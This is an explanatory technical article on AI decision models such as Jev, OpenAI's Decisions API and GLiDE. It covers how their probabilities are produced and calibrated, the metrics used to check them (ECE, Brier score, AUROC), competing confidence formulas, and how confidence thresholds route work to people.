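# AI decision models and their stated confidence: calibration, thresholds, routing and the reporting of uncertainty

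## Decision models and the meaning of calibration

A decision model is an AI model that picks one answer from a list its caller supplies and returns a probability for every answer. It writes no text. Programs use such models for small judgments that come up thousands of times a day, and the probability matters as much as the answer because the program's next step usually depends on it.

A customer writes to a software company's support desk that the company charged them twice in March and that they now can't log in to get the invoice. The desk's software sends the message to a decision model through a decision API, the interface through which a program sends the model a question and receives its answer. The request includes the question "Which team should handle this ticket?" and four permitted answers: billing, account access, technical support and other. The model returns a probability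 for each answer: 0.80 for billing, 0.15 for account access, 0.03 for technical support and 0.02 for other. Under a rule written by the company's programmers, a ticket goes straight to the most probable team's queue if that team's probability is 0.75 or more. Otherwise, a person reads the ticket and decides. This ticket therefore goes to billing, and nobody reads it until someone on that team opens it.

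The 0.80 is the system's stated confidence, the probability attached to the answer it chose. Passing the doubtful tickets to a person or another model is called deferral. The rule only makes sense if 0.80 is related to how often "billing" turns out to be correct. The response alone is not enough to tell whether it is, so somebody has to check the answers against what the tickets were really about.

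### How decision APIs arrived

Software could do all of this before 2026, but less conveniently. Programmers either wrote rigid rules or asked a chat model to reply in a set format and then parsed the text. Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) describes this pattern as common among users of its workflow product. The research ideas are older too. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces the interface back to methods that read off a language model's probabilities for a few labels, and to classifiers with a "reject option", which pass on doubtful cases instead of labelling them.

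On 15 September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe opened early access to Jev, a new commercial model that only chooses among declared options. Its founder, Almeida, who had earlier worked at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT, made the case for it in a launch post dated 14 September, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). The post borrows the label "System One" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. It gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens (word fragments), with output free. Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on Jev and similar models posted between 19 and 24 September alone.

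OpenAI came next with its Decisions API, which its *Changelog* dates to 6 October for the beta and 22 October for the general release. Both ran on GPT-6 Luna, a low-priced member of the GPT-6 family. The programmer Simon Willison had already written a tool for querying Jev and wrote a matching one for OpenAI's service on the day of the beta. In its release note, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) calls the new interface "Jev-style" and points out that it supports the same three kinds of question: yes or no, a choice among options, and a score on a scale. Microsoft previewed its own model on 9 October, at the same price as Jev. By 20 October, Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a post co-written with Hamel Husain, had compared six models from five companies on the same task: Jev, Perplexity's Decider, two versions of Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's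 service. Google entered on 11 November, and Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, put the word "calibrated" in the title of the announcement.

Much of the demand for decision models comes from the cost and delay of using chat models. An application may make dozens of these judgments while handling one request, and a chat model that takes seconds over each is too slow. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's early customers mostly describe uses similar to the ticket queue. Box, which stores companies' documents, classifies business files and sends the lower-confidence ones to human reviewers. Ramp, a finance company, identifies which piece of work each of its AI bills belongs to.

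Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, uses a decision model to score the risk of each shell command before it runs. Its AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) write these commands to repair faults without a person's involvement. A misrouted ticket wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a harmful command that gets a low risk score may take down the system it was supposed to fix.

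Tang and Zheng sort the uses of decision models by what the model controls and what happens when its confidence is low, since the consequences of an error vary greatly by role. In a pipeline like the support desk's, an error in one decision doesn't affect the others. When a model controls a sequence of actions, such as an agent's tool calls, errors can compound. Other systems use a decision model to judge another model's output, or to label data for research, where a small systematic error affects every later result.

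The customers' figures are encouraging. Datadog reports that its 95th-percentile latency is one fortieth of what it was with frontier models, at comparable accuracy. Box reports the same accuracy as before on 30 insurance certificates, a small test in which a single answer changes the result by over three percentage points. But these figures cover only speed, cost, accuracy and customer outcomes, not whether answers given a confidence of 0.80 are right 80% of the time. Box also sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers, a practice that depends on confidence being related to accuracy.

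### What calibration is, and how to compute it

A system is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.80 confidence are correct.

Suppose that the support desk has staff check a hundred routed tickets and, for simplicity, that the model returned only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
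|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 47 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each group of similarly confident answers, we calculate the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the share that were right. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.005 + 0.030 + 0.030 = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. This average doesn't show how the error varies with confidence. The model is almost perfectly calibrated at 0.95, but at 0.80, its stated confidence for the double-charged customer's ticket, it has been right only 70% of the time.

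Any ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, and it is unreliable when the sample is small. Real models return confidences such as 0.83, 0.87 and 0.91, so whoever runs the test has to decide which answers to group together, often by cutting the scale into ten equal bands. A different cut can give a different ECE from the same answers, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a band cancel out. Sample size matters because a model that was right 60% of the time on answers given at 0.60 would still get nine or fewer right out of 20 about one time in eight. Likewise, a model that was right 80% of the time on answers given at 0.80 would get 21 or fewer right out of 30 about one time in eight. A hundred checked tickets are enough to suspect overconfidence but too few to measure it well.

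The Brier score is a second measure, and it needs no grouping. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For these hundred tickets it is 0.148. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score only by reporting the true probability.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking quality

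The model got 77 of the same hundred tickets right, so its accuracy is 77%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the stated confidence, while calibration is how well that confidence matches the results. Ranking quality is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Its standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. For the tickets it is about 0.78.

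People run these properties together all the time, and a pair of extreme models is the quickest way to pull them apart. Saha's test used 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing, and each decision model had to return the probability that a log contained a failure, such as a botched booking. Suppose that 20 of the 100 logs do. (The number here is the probability of a failure, rather than confidence in a chosen answer.)

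One model returns 0.20 for every log, which is the overall share of logs that contain a failure (the base rate). It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because exactly 20% of the logs it scores at 0.20 contain a failure. But since every log gets the same score, its AUROC is 0.5, and an engineer with time to read twenty logs would do no better using the scores than choosing logs at random.

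The other model, which Saha describes, returns 0.40 for every log with a failure and 0.10 for every log without one. These are poor probabilities, since all of the logs at 0.40 contain a failure and none of those at 0.10 do. The ECE is 0.20 under the assumed mix. Yet the model separates the two groups perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off of 0.30 catches every failure with no false alarms.

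With the customary cut-off of 0.50, both models flag nothing and are 80% accurate. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would see no difference between a model that provides no information about individual logs and one that separates them perfectly. The miscalibrated model has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.16, because the score depends on how well a model separates the logs as well as on its calibration. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove good calibration. The second model can be repaired, since a batch of labelled logs would show that 0.40 in fact means "failure", and a simple adjustment could correct the levels. No adjustment of the numbers can help the first model, because its output gives the program no way to tell one log from another.

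Vendors blur the distinction too. Almeida's launch post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking. A model that was right 60% of the time at 0.95 and 40% of the time at 0.60 would fit that description but still be badly overconfident. Elsewhere the post promises "epistemically honest probabilities", which is closer to the usual meaning of calibration. Good ranking is enough for a programmer who wants the most doubtful tickets read first. Acting at 0.75 because one error in four is tolerable requires calibration, since it assumes that a stated 0.75 means a 75% chance of being right.

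Two measures describe the results of such a rule. Coverage is the share of cases that the program decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With the support desk's cut-off of 0.75, the program files the tickets at 0.95 and at 0.80, which is 80 of the 100, and puts 12 of them in the wrong queue. Coverage is therefore 80% and selective risk is 15%, whereas the stated confidences implied about 8.5 wrong tickets, or a little under 11%. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 lowers selective risk to 6% but also lowers coverage to 50%, so the staff have to read thirty more tickets. Better ranking eases this trade-off by concentrating the errors among the low-confidence tickets, which staff will read. If the confidences are also better calibrated, the company can use them to predict the error rate before the errors occur.

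### A number about groups

"Right 80% of the time" can only describe a collection of answers. The double-charged customer's ticket either belongs with billing or it doesn't, so the 0.80 is not a fact about that ticket alone. The same ticket can be part of many collections.

Two perfectly calibrated models can state different confidence in the same choice. Suppose both models choose the same team for each of 100 tickets, and 80 of those choices are right. The first gives every choice a confidence of 0.80. The second gives 0.90 to 60 of the choices, of which 54 are right, and 0.65 to the other 40, of which 26 are right. If the double-charge ticket is among those 40, its confidence is 0.80 from the first model and 0.65 from the second, and neither number is a mistake. With a cut-off of 0.75, the program files the ticket automatically if it uses the first model and asks a person if it uses the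 second. Calibration doesn't determine which treatment is right for this ticket. The second model is more useful because it ranks the choices, giving higher confidence to the group that is right more often.

Calibration over a whole collection also does not guarantee calibration on its parts. The desk's answers at 0.80 might be right 92% of the time on English messages and 68% of the time on Portuguese ones. With equal numbers of each, 80% are right overall, which matches the stated confidence, but Portuguese-speaking customers get far worse service than that figure suggests. In one of the studies that Tang and Zheng review, on detecting misaligned behaviour in AI systems, the ECE was 0.047 with all the test sets pooled, but the median for a single test set was 0.168.

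Even when a stated confidence is calibrated for exactly the right group of cases, it does not settle whether a program should act. Suppose a decision model gives each of a thousand agent commands a 0.99 probability of being safe, and is perfectly calibrated on commands of that kind. About ten of them will be unsafe. A program that runs every command rated 0.99 will run those ten, because they have the same score as the safe ones. An error rate of one in a hundred would be very good for a support desk, but it may be intolerable for commands that can delete a customer's database.

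## What a decision API returns and what each number means

Checking whether a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.80 requires knowing which number in its response to check. Some numbers are probabilities of a particular answer, others are averages over a scale, and a field called "confidence" may be calculated with any of several formulas.

### The request

A request contains the material to judge and a list of questions about it. *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from Jevals, a site that benchmarks Jev against chat models, reproduces a real request. In it, a customer writes that a third payout in one week has bounced and that two contractors need paying by Friday. The four questions are which team should handle the ticket, whether the customer needs a reply today, how frustrated they are, and whether they want a refund. Jev answered all four in 0.45 seconds.

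Jev calls the material the "state". It can be text or JSON, a common format for structured data, and the model can take in about 32,000 tokens. Each question has a type, an instruction, and criteria that describe the possible answers in words. OpenAI's service also accepts images and allows up to 400 questions per request, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*. OpenAI's API reference lists the limits for a JSON input as 256 kibibytes, 10,000 values, and 32 levels of nesting.

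The wording of the criteria determines what the probability is about. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, labelled 20 short support tickets by hand and used Google's Gemini Decision 1 to estimate the probability that each was about billing. The criteria defined a yes as "About charges, invoices, payments or refunds". One customer had reached the plan's seat limit and wanted to know what would happen to the extra users. Another needed last year's statements for an audit. Levin had labelled both tickets as billing, but the model gave them probabilities of 0.415 and 0.406, so a program with the usual cut-off of 0.50 would send both to the wrong queue.

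Neither message mentions a charge, an invoice, a payment or a refund, so the low numbers are defensible under the criteria even though they disagree with the labels. A company can easily run into this problem when it tests a model against old tickets, because its records show which team resolved each ticket, and that may depend on habits that nobody wrote into the request. Levin advises checking that stored labels record the same judgment the model is asked to make before using them.

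Jev also answers each question separately, without using its answers to the others. If it returns 0.70 for each of two yes/no questions, the probability that both conditions hold could be anything from 0.40 to 0.70. Multiplying them gives 0.49, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. A program that depends on both conditions should include a separate question about whether both hold.

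### Yes or no, a choice, a score

OpenAI and TypeSafe use the same names for two of the three question types and differ only on the yes/no question.

| Question | OpenAI's name | Jev's name | Main number in Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | predicate | noul | Probability of yes |
| Which of these? | choice | choice | Probability of each option |
| How much, on this scale? | score | score | Expected level, with the probability of each level |

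"Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the standard name for a random variable with two outcomes. A predicate likewise returns the probability that a condition is true. When Willison asked OpenAI's service whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, the answer had three fields: the question's type, its name, and a probability of 0.0.

The stated confidence in a yes-or-no answer is the probability of yes or one minus that probability, whichever is larger. Jev gave a probability of 0.07 that the customer with the bounced payouts was asking for a refund, which is a "no" with 0.93 confidence. A program that sends an answer to a person whenever the probability of yes is below 0.75 would send this one, although it is among the clearest in the response.

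For a choice, Jev returns the selected option and the probabilities of all the options, up to 255 of them. The full list can matter more than the selected option. In another example from Jevals, a coding agent fixing a failing login test proposes a command that would forcibly overwrite the project's main branch. The permitted answers are to run the command, ask a person first, or block it. Jev chose "ask" at 0.50, with "block" at 0.49. That leaves only about 0.01 for running the command, so the uncertainty is about which precaution to take. A program that looked only at the top probability would miss this and treat the case as very uncertain.

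For a score, the caller supplies between two and ten ordered levels. Jev gives each level a probability and reports the expected level, the average of the level numbers weighted by those probabilities. In a Jevals example, a restaurant review praises the view but complains of slow service. With the levels numbered from zero, Jev gave a probability of 0.69 to level 1 ("Mixed") and 0.31 to level 2 ("Positive"), so the score is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31.

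An expected level is useful for sorting, the use Jevals recommends, but it doesn't measure how certain the model is. A review equally likely to be "Mixed" or "Positive" scores 1.5. So does one equally likely to be "Negative" (level 0) or "Glowing" (level 3), perhaps because it may be sarcastic. A restaurant would want a person to read the second review, and only the separate probabilities distinguish it from the first. The average also treats the step from "Negative" to "Mixed" as equal to the step from "Positive" to "Glowing", which the caller may not agree with.

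Rounding the score to the nearest level loses information too. The customer with the bounced payouts got 2.34 on a scale from 0 ("Calm") to 3 ("Angry"). "Frustrated", level 2, had a probability of 0.66. For the average to be 2.34, nearly all of the remaining 0.34 must be on "Angry". Rounding down to "Frustrated" therefore discards about a one-in-three chance that the customer is angry.

### Three formulas for confidence

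Vendors often return a single number called "confidence" alongside the probabilities. Three formulas are in use, and they can give very different results for the same answer.

The simplest number is the top probability, which is the stated confidence defined earlier. If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its confidence is 0.6.

Another measure of confidence is one minus normalised entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. To compute it, we multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.898. The largest possible value for three options is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.099, which occurs when all three are equally likely. Dividing 0.898 by 1.099 gives a normalised entropy of 0.82, so the confidence is 0.18.

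Jev's formula for confidence is (k·p_max − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and p_max is the top probability. Confidence rises from 0 when the probabilities are evenly split (one third each for three options) to 1 when the top probability is 1. For the same example, the confidence is (3 × 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.40.

| Probabilities | Top probability | One minus normalised entropy | Jev's formula |
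|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.58, 0.42, 0 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The formulas can rank two answers in opposite orders. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to the three options for one ticket, and 0.58, 0.42 and 0 for another. The first answer is slightly more certain by top probability, but the second is much more certain by entropy because the model has ruled out one option completely. If only the less certain ticket can go to a human reviewer, that is the second ticket by top probability and the first by entropy.

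Ranking answers by Jev's confidence always gives the same order as ranking them by top probability when the number of options is the same. The order can differ when the number of options differs. A yes/no answer at 0.60 gets a confidence of 0.20, while a choice among ten options with a top probability of 0.55 gets 0.50. This makes some sense, since 0.60 is barely better than a coin toss and 0.55 is far above an even split among ten. But if both probabilities are calibrated, the yes/no answer is more likely to be right despite its lower confidence.

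The last row of the table is the double-charged customer's ticket. If the support desk's programmers switched to a service that uses Jev's formula and kept their cut-off of 0.75, this ticket's confidence would be 0.73 and a person would have to read it, even though the probabilities had not changed. To keep the old behaviour with four options, the programmers would need to lower the cut-off to 0.67.

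Entropy-based confidence can't be calculated from the top probability alone. With four options and a top probability of 0.80, it can be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the other 0.20 is divided. Even a correct conversion between formulas would not make two models' probabilities equally accurate, so a threshold chosen for one API can't be used with another without testing it again.

The choice of formula also affects calibration measurements. Suppose a model is right on exactly 80% of the four-option questions where its top probability is 0.80. Jev's formula converts that probability to a confidence of 0.73, so someone who compared the confidence with the 80% accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model was underconfident. Neither Jev's formula nor the entropy formula gives a probability of being right, so calibration tests should use the underlying probabilities.

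The name of a confidence field doesn't show which formula produced it. In Levin's test, Gemini gave a ticket about a failing payment card a yes-probability of 0.853 and a separate confidence of 0.853. This is consistent with the confidence being the top probability, since Jev's formula would give 0.71 and the entropy formula 0.40. It is also consistent with a field that merely repeats the probability of yes. An answer of "no" would distinguish these two possibilities, because the top probability would then be above one half and the probability of yes below it. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* describes another decision model that returns both probabilities and confidence values, which are used to route results to an automated action, human review or a fallback.

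scio's *Confidence Scores*, part of the documentation for a software library, treats only the order of the scores as meaningful, on the grounds that most ways of computing confidence have no natural scale. That is a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar confidence field, but the order is meaningful only among scores computed with the same formula. OpenAI's *Decisions*, the official guide to its service, advises developers to set thresholds using labelled examples from their own application. Levin suggests at least 100 to 150 examples of each answer, and more when an answer is rare.

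### Limits of the numbers

Levin's yes-probability for the payment-card ticket was 0.8528589448473877. Nearly all of those digits are useless as evidence about the ticket, but rounding them off can still cause harm. If an API, or the software that logs its answers, rounds to two decimals, only 101 values are possible. That makes no difference to a support desk, but an operator might want to run an agent's shell commands only when their probability of being safe is at least 0.999. After rounding, 0.996 and 0.9999 both appear as 1.00, and no threshold can separate them. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, up to 500 of every 100,000 commands shown at 1.00 could be unsafe.

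An exact 0 or 1 therefore needs careful interpretation. Willison's 0.0 for mammals in the pelican photograph might be a very small number after rounding, but taken literally it means that a mammal was impossible. The difference matters under some proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so giving a correct answer a probability of 0 even once makes the total penalty infinite.

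Vendors may also differ in how often they return extreme values. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, relays a report by Willison that Jev and OpenAI's service answer yes/no questions with 1.0 or 0.0, whereas Gemini returned values such as 0.92 and 0.05 in a test on a video. This can't be true of Jev in general, because Jevals recorded yes-probabilities of 0.89, 0.23 and 0.96. It is doubtful for OpenAI's service too, because Saha treated choosing a threshold for it as a real decision, and the choice would matter little if the service only returned 0 or 1. Owen's advice that anyone who switches models should look for code that tests whether an answer equals 1.0 is still good, because such code would ignore a yes at 0.92.

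Identical requests can return different numbers. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The differences are usually small, but they can change the selected answer when the top two options are close, as a shift of 0.01 from "ask" to "block" would in the overwritten-branch example. If a decision may need to be explained later, the program should store the response it acted on and the model's version, because repeating the request might not reproduce that response.

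An incomplete list of options causes a different kind of error. The probabilities in a choice must sum to one, so the model has to divide all of the probability among the options even when none of them fits. Suppose a restaurant's software allows four answers: make a booking, change one, cancel one or ask a question. A customer writes that the soup made their son ill. The model might return 0.90 for asking a question because the other three options fit even worse. That number is relative to the other three options, and it doesn't mean there is a 90% chance the customer has a question.

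Jevals recommends adding an "other" option for this reason. This option helps only if the criteria make clear what belongs there, and the developer should test it on messages that fit nowhere else. The developer can also ask a separate yes/no question for each option. The probabilities of "yes" don't have to sum to one, so all four can be low for the message about the soup, and two can be high for a customer who wants to cancel one booking and make another.

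### Deferral and "I don't know"

"Other" means the right answer is missing from the list, while "I don't know" means the model can't determine which answer is right. For example, "I don't know" fits a ticket that reads "It's still not working", because the ticket surely belongs to one of the support desk's teams but the message doesn't show which.

The calling program can decide to defer such a ticket to a person. The model returns the same probabilities whether the cut-off is 0.60 or 0.90, so the company can try different cut-offs on saved responses without calling the model again. The person who gets the ticket can see the model's best guesses.

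A model abstains when it chooses to answer "I don't know", which it can do only if the caller offers that answer. In a decision API, the answer is one more option, and its probability comes out of the others' share. Suppose the support desk adds "cannot tell from the message", and the model gives it 0.20 for the double-charged customer's ticket. If the other four options keep their old proportions, billing falls from 0.80 to 0.64. The ticket now fails the desk's cut-off of 0.75, although billing is as likely relative to the other teams as before. The programmers have to choose a new cut-off or rescale the remaining probabilities.

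The 0.20 is also harder to interpret. The desk can check the probability of "billing" against the team that resolved the ticket, but no team corresponds to "cannot tell". The desk can test the 0.20 only if the criteria define "cannot tell" as a claim about the message, such as "an experienced member of staff could not choose a team from this text alone", and staff label some tickets using that definition.

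A chat model that can write "I don't know" applies a cut-off that the caller can't see. The caller can try to set it by stating the stakes in the prompt. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 0.75. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile when p is above L/(1 + L). The cut-off is 0.90 for a penalty of nine points and 0.99 for a penalty of 99.

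Writing those stakes into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. A developer can test this by recording the model's confidence on a set of questions with no option to abstain, then asking the same questions under several penalties. Abstentions should become more common as the penalty rises, and they should fall on the questions where confidence was low. The developer needs to check both, because the same abstention rate can lead to different error rates. The support desk's model got 77 of 100 tickets right. If it abstained on 20 at random, its error rate on the rest would still be about 23%, but if it abstained on the 20 tickets with a confidence of 0.60, the error rate would fall to 15%.

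### Getting a confidence from a text model

Chat models usually return an answer with no probability attached. Jevals gave the ticket about bounced payouts to both Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google chat model. Gemini's four answers matched Jev's and took 1.38 seconds, but they came as a bulleted list without any numbers. A developer can get a confidence from such a model by reading the token probabilities, asking the model for it, or sampling the answer several times.

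Token probabilities come closest to what a decision API provides. A language model writes one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, known as logprobs. If the model replies with JSON whose "category" field contains "billing", the probability of the token "billing" is a natural measure of confidence. For a label made of several tokens, the developer multiplies their probabilities or, equivalently, adds their logprobs.

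The developer has to pick out the tokens that make up the value. Most of a JSON reply consists of brackets, quotation marks and field names, which the model produces with near certainty. If five such tokens have a probability of 1.00 and "billing" has 0.60, the average is 0.93, which mostly reflects the model's certainty about JSON syntax. The Python library *llm-structured-confidence* solves this by matching the logprobs to the position of each value and discarding the structural tokens. Token probabilities also apply to a particular string. If the prompt doesn't fix the permitted labels, the model may divide its probability between "billing" and "payments", and each label will have a lower probability than the category they both name.

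The library works with OpenAI, Gemini and compatible providers, so those two companies make token probabilities available for at least some of their text models. A developer needs to check the particular model and its reasoning setting, which can range from "none" to "max" in OpenAI's API reference. When a reasoning model does return token probabilities for its final answer, they measure only how likely that answer is given the reasoning the model has just written. For example, the model might start with billing and account access about equally likely, write three sentences in favour of billing, and then produce that label with a probability of 0.99. In another run, it could write in favour of account access and produce that label with a similarly high probability.

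The easiest way to get a confidence number is to ask the model for one, from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This works with any text API. But the model generates this number as text, just as it does the label, and the number need not match the token probabilities. A model can write "95" after a label to which it gave a probability of 0.60. The written number may still be informative, but a developer can find that out only by comparing it with results.

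Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how often the answers agree. Box uses a version of this in Box Extract, its service for pulling facts out of documents. It combines several language-model responses, measures their consistency and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each extracted field, along with a level of low, medium or high. Box says the scores are calibrated to approximate the chance that the extracted value is correct.

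Sampling needs no access to token probabilities, and it also captures the variation between different lines of reasoning. But ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one and still give only a rough estimate. If a model answers "billing" 80% of the time, all ten samples will be "billing" about one time in nine, and six or fewer will be "billing" about one time in eight. The same ticket could therefore score 1.0 one time and 0.6 the next. For facts such as dates, the software also has to recognise that "3 March" and "March 3" are the same answer. Agreement measures only how consistent the model is, so if it misreads a smudged invoice number the same way every time, all ten samples will agree on the wrong number.

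## How the probabilities are produced and trained

A decision model's probabilities come from a single pass through a neural network. TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev works, so the clearest example is GLiDE, a family of open models from Fastino Labs. Allahyar, White and colleagues (*GLiDE*, 2026) built the version described here from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters.

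### One pass through the model

For the double-charged customer's ticket, the software puts the message, the question and the four permitted answers into one sequence of tokens and gives each answer a short code: A for billing, B for account access, C for technical support and D for other. The sequence ends with "Answer: (", so the natural next token is one of the codes.

The network represents each token as a vector, a list of 5,120 numbers, and each of its 64 layers updates these vectors with information from other tokens. After the final layer, GLiDE uses only the last token's vector. A component called the readout turns this vector into 255 scores, one for each possible code (the 26 letters, then two-letter codes), so a question can have at most 255 options. This ticket has four, so the software drops the other 251 scores and converts the remaining four into probabilities. The whole process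 takes a median of 93 milliseconds on one GPU.

Allahyar and colleagues started the readout as a copy of the parts of the original language model that score the same codes as next tokens. Before any further training, GLiDE's score for A is therefore exactly the language model's score for writing "A".

Allahyar and colleagues made a bigger change to how the network processes text. In an ordinary language model, each token can use only the tokens before it, because later ones don't exist yet when the model is writing. A ticket is complete before the model starts, so this restriction only withholds useful information. The model would process the customer's message without using the question, and "billing" without using the alternatives. They removed the restriction in the 16 layers where tokens have direct access to one another. They didn't change the other 48 layers, which carry a running summary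 from left to right. The altered model can no longer write text, and it needs retraining because its weights were trained without information from later tokens.

If a request contains several questions, GLiDE builds a separate sequence for each and runs them as one batch. Cloudflare's Clef puts all the questions into one prompt. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) compared the two arrangements on the same small model. Accuracy was about the same, and the shared prompt ran 1.6 times faster.

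### Softmax and temperature

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Many systems first divide the scores by a number called the temperature, T:

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)]

In this formula, z is a score and k is the number of options. Suppose a ticket has three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0. With T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first option gets a probability of 7.39/11.11 = 0.665.

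| Option | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Account access | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Technical support | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

The temperature never changes which option is most probable, but it can change what the program does. With a cut-off of 0.75, the support desk would file this ticket automatically at T = 0.5 and give it to a person at T = 1, even though the network's scores are the same in both cases. Softmax guarantees only that the numbers are positive and sum to one, which would also be true if the scores were random.

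Dropping the unused scores can also hide a fault. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, read option probabilities from ordinary language models without retraining them, and recorded how much of the next-token probability fell on the permitted codes. With one model, the prompt ended in the wrong place and that share was 0.000, so the model was about to write something else. The answers still looked plausible because softmax had rescaled the permitted codes' tiny probabilities to sum to one.

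Even with a correct prompt, the raw probabilities depend partly on the order of the options. On two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed the answer for about a third of the items, averaged over eleven models. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 14% and 18% by asking each question with every rotation of the list and averaging the results, which takes 20 passes instead of one. GLiDE's developers instead shuffle the options during training, which should make the model less sensitive to their order but doesn't guarantee it.

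### What ordinary training rewards

Language models first learn to predict the next token in very large text collections. This training rewards accurate probabilities of what a writer will put next. If most web pages repeat the same mistake, a good predictor should give that mistake a high probability. Models also pick up writing habits unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured "Yes" over "No", and earlier letters over later ones, whatever the input.

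Chat models then usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. When the reward is based on which replies people prefer, it doesn't measure how often replies stated with 80% confidence are right, so if raters like a confident tone, the model learns to use one.

Rewarding correct answers pushes the model towards certainty. Suppose billing is the right team for 80% of tickets like the double-charged customer's, and account access for the other 20%. With one point for each right answer, a model that picks the two teams with those probabilities averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points per ticket. A model that always picks billing averages 0.80. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives billing a probability of 1, although the correct probability is 0.8. If the model writes its confidence as a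 separate number, that number has no effect on the reward.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let p be the true probability that billing is right and q the probability the model reports. The squared penalty is (1 − q)² when billing is right and q² when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model reports the true probability. With p = 0.80, reporting 0.80 gives an expected penalty of 0.16. Reporting 0.95 raises it to 0.1825, and reporting either 0.60 or 1.00 raises it to 0.20.

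This depends on squaring the difference between the report and the outcome. Without squaring, for an event with a probability of 0.80, the average penalty would be 0.32 for reporting 0.80 and 0.20 for reporting 1.00, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

The logarithmic score is also lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.99 scores 0.98 under the squared penalty and 4.6 under the logarithmic one.

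In practice neither score guarantees calibration on new cases. A model that sees the same training tickets repeatedly may memorise them, and it then scores best by reporting near-certainty about them. It may be just as confident about tickets it has never seen. Rastogi notes that a model trained with the logarithmic score can rank options well and still state the wrong confidence. Rastogi therefore fits a temperature to every model after training, using examples kept out of training.

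### Training decision models for calibration

In training, the logarithmic score is usually called cross-entropy. It is the standard loss for classifiers, and several open decision models add a Brier term to it. Tang and Zheng describe two such models, and *JevBench* (2026) lists others, including Open-Jev-9B and Von 1.3. Both terms are lowest at the true probability, so their sum is too.

The two parts differ in how strongly they correct mistakes. When a model assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the answer labeled correct on a yes/no question, cross-entropy's gradient on the model's logits is about fifty times as large as the Brier score's. The larger correction is useful if the model is badly wrong, but harmful if the label is wrong.

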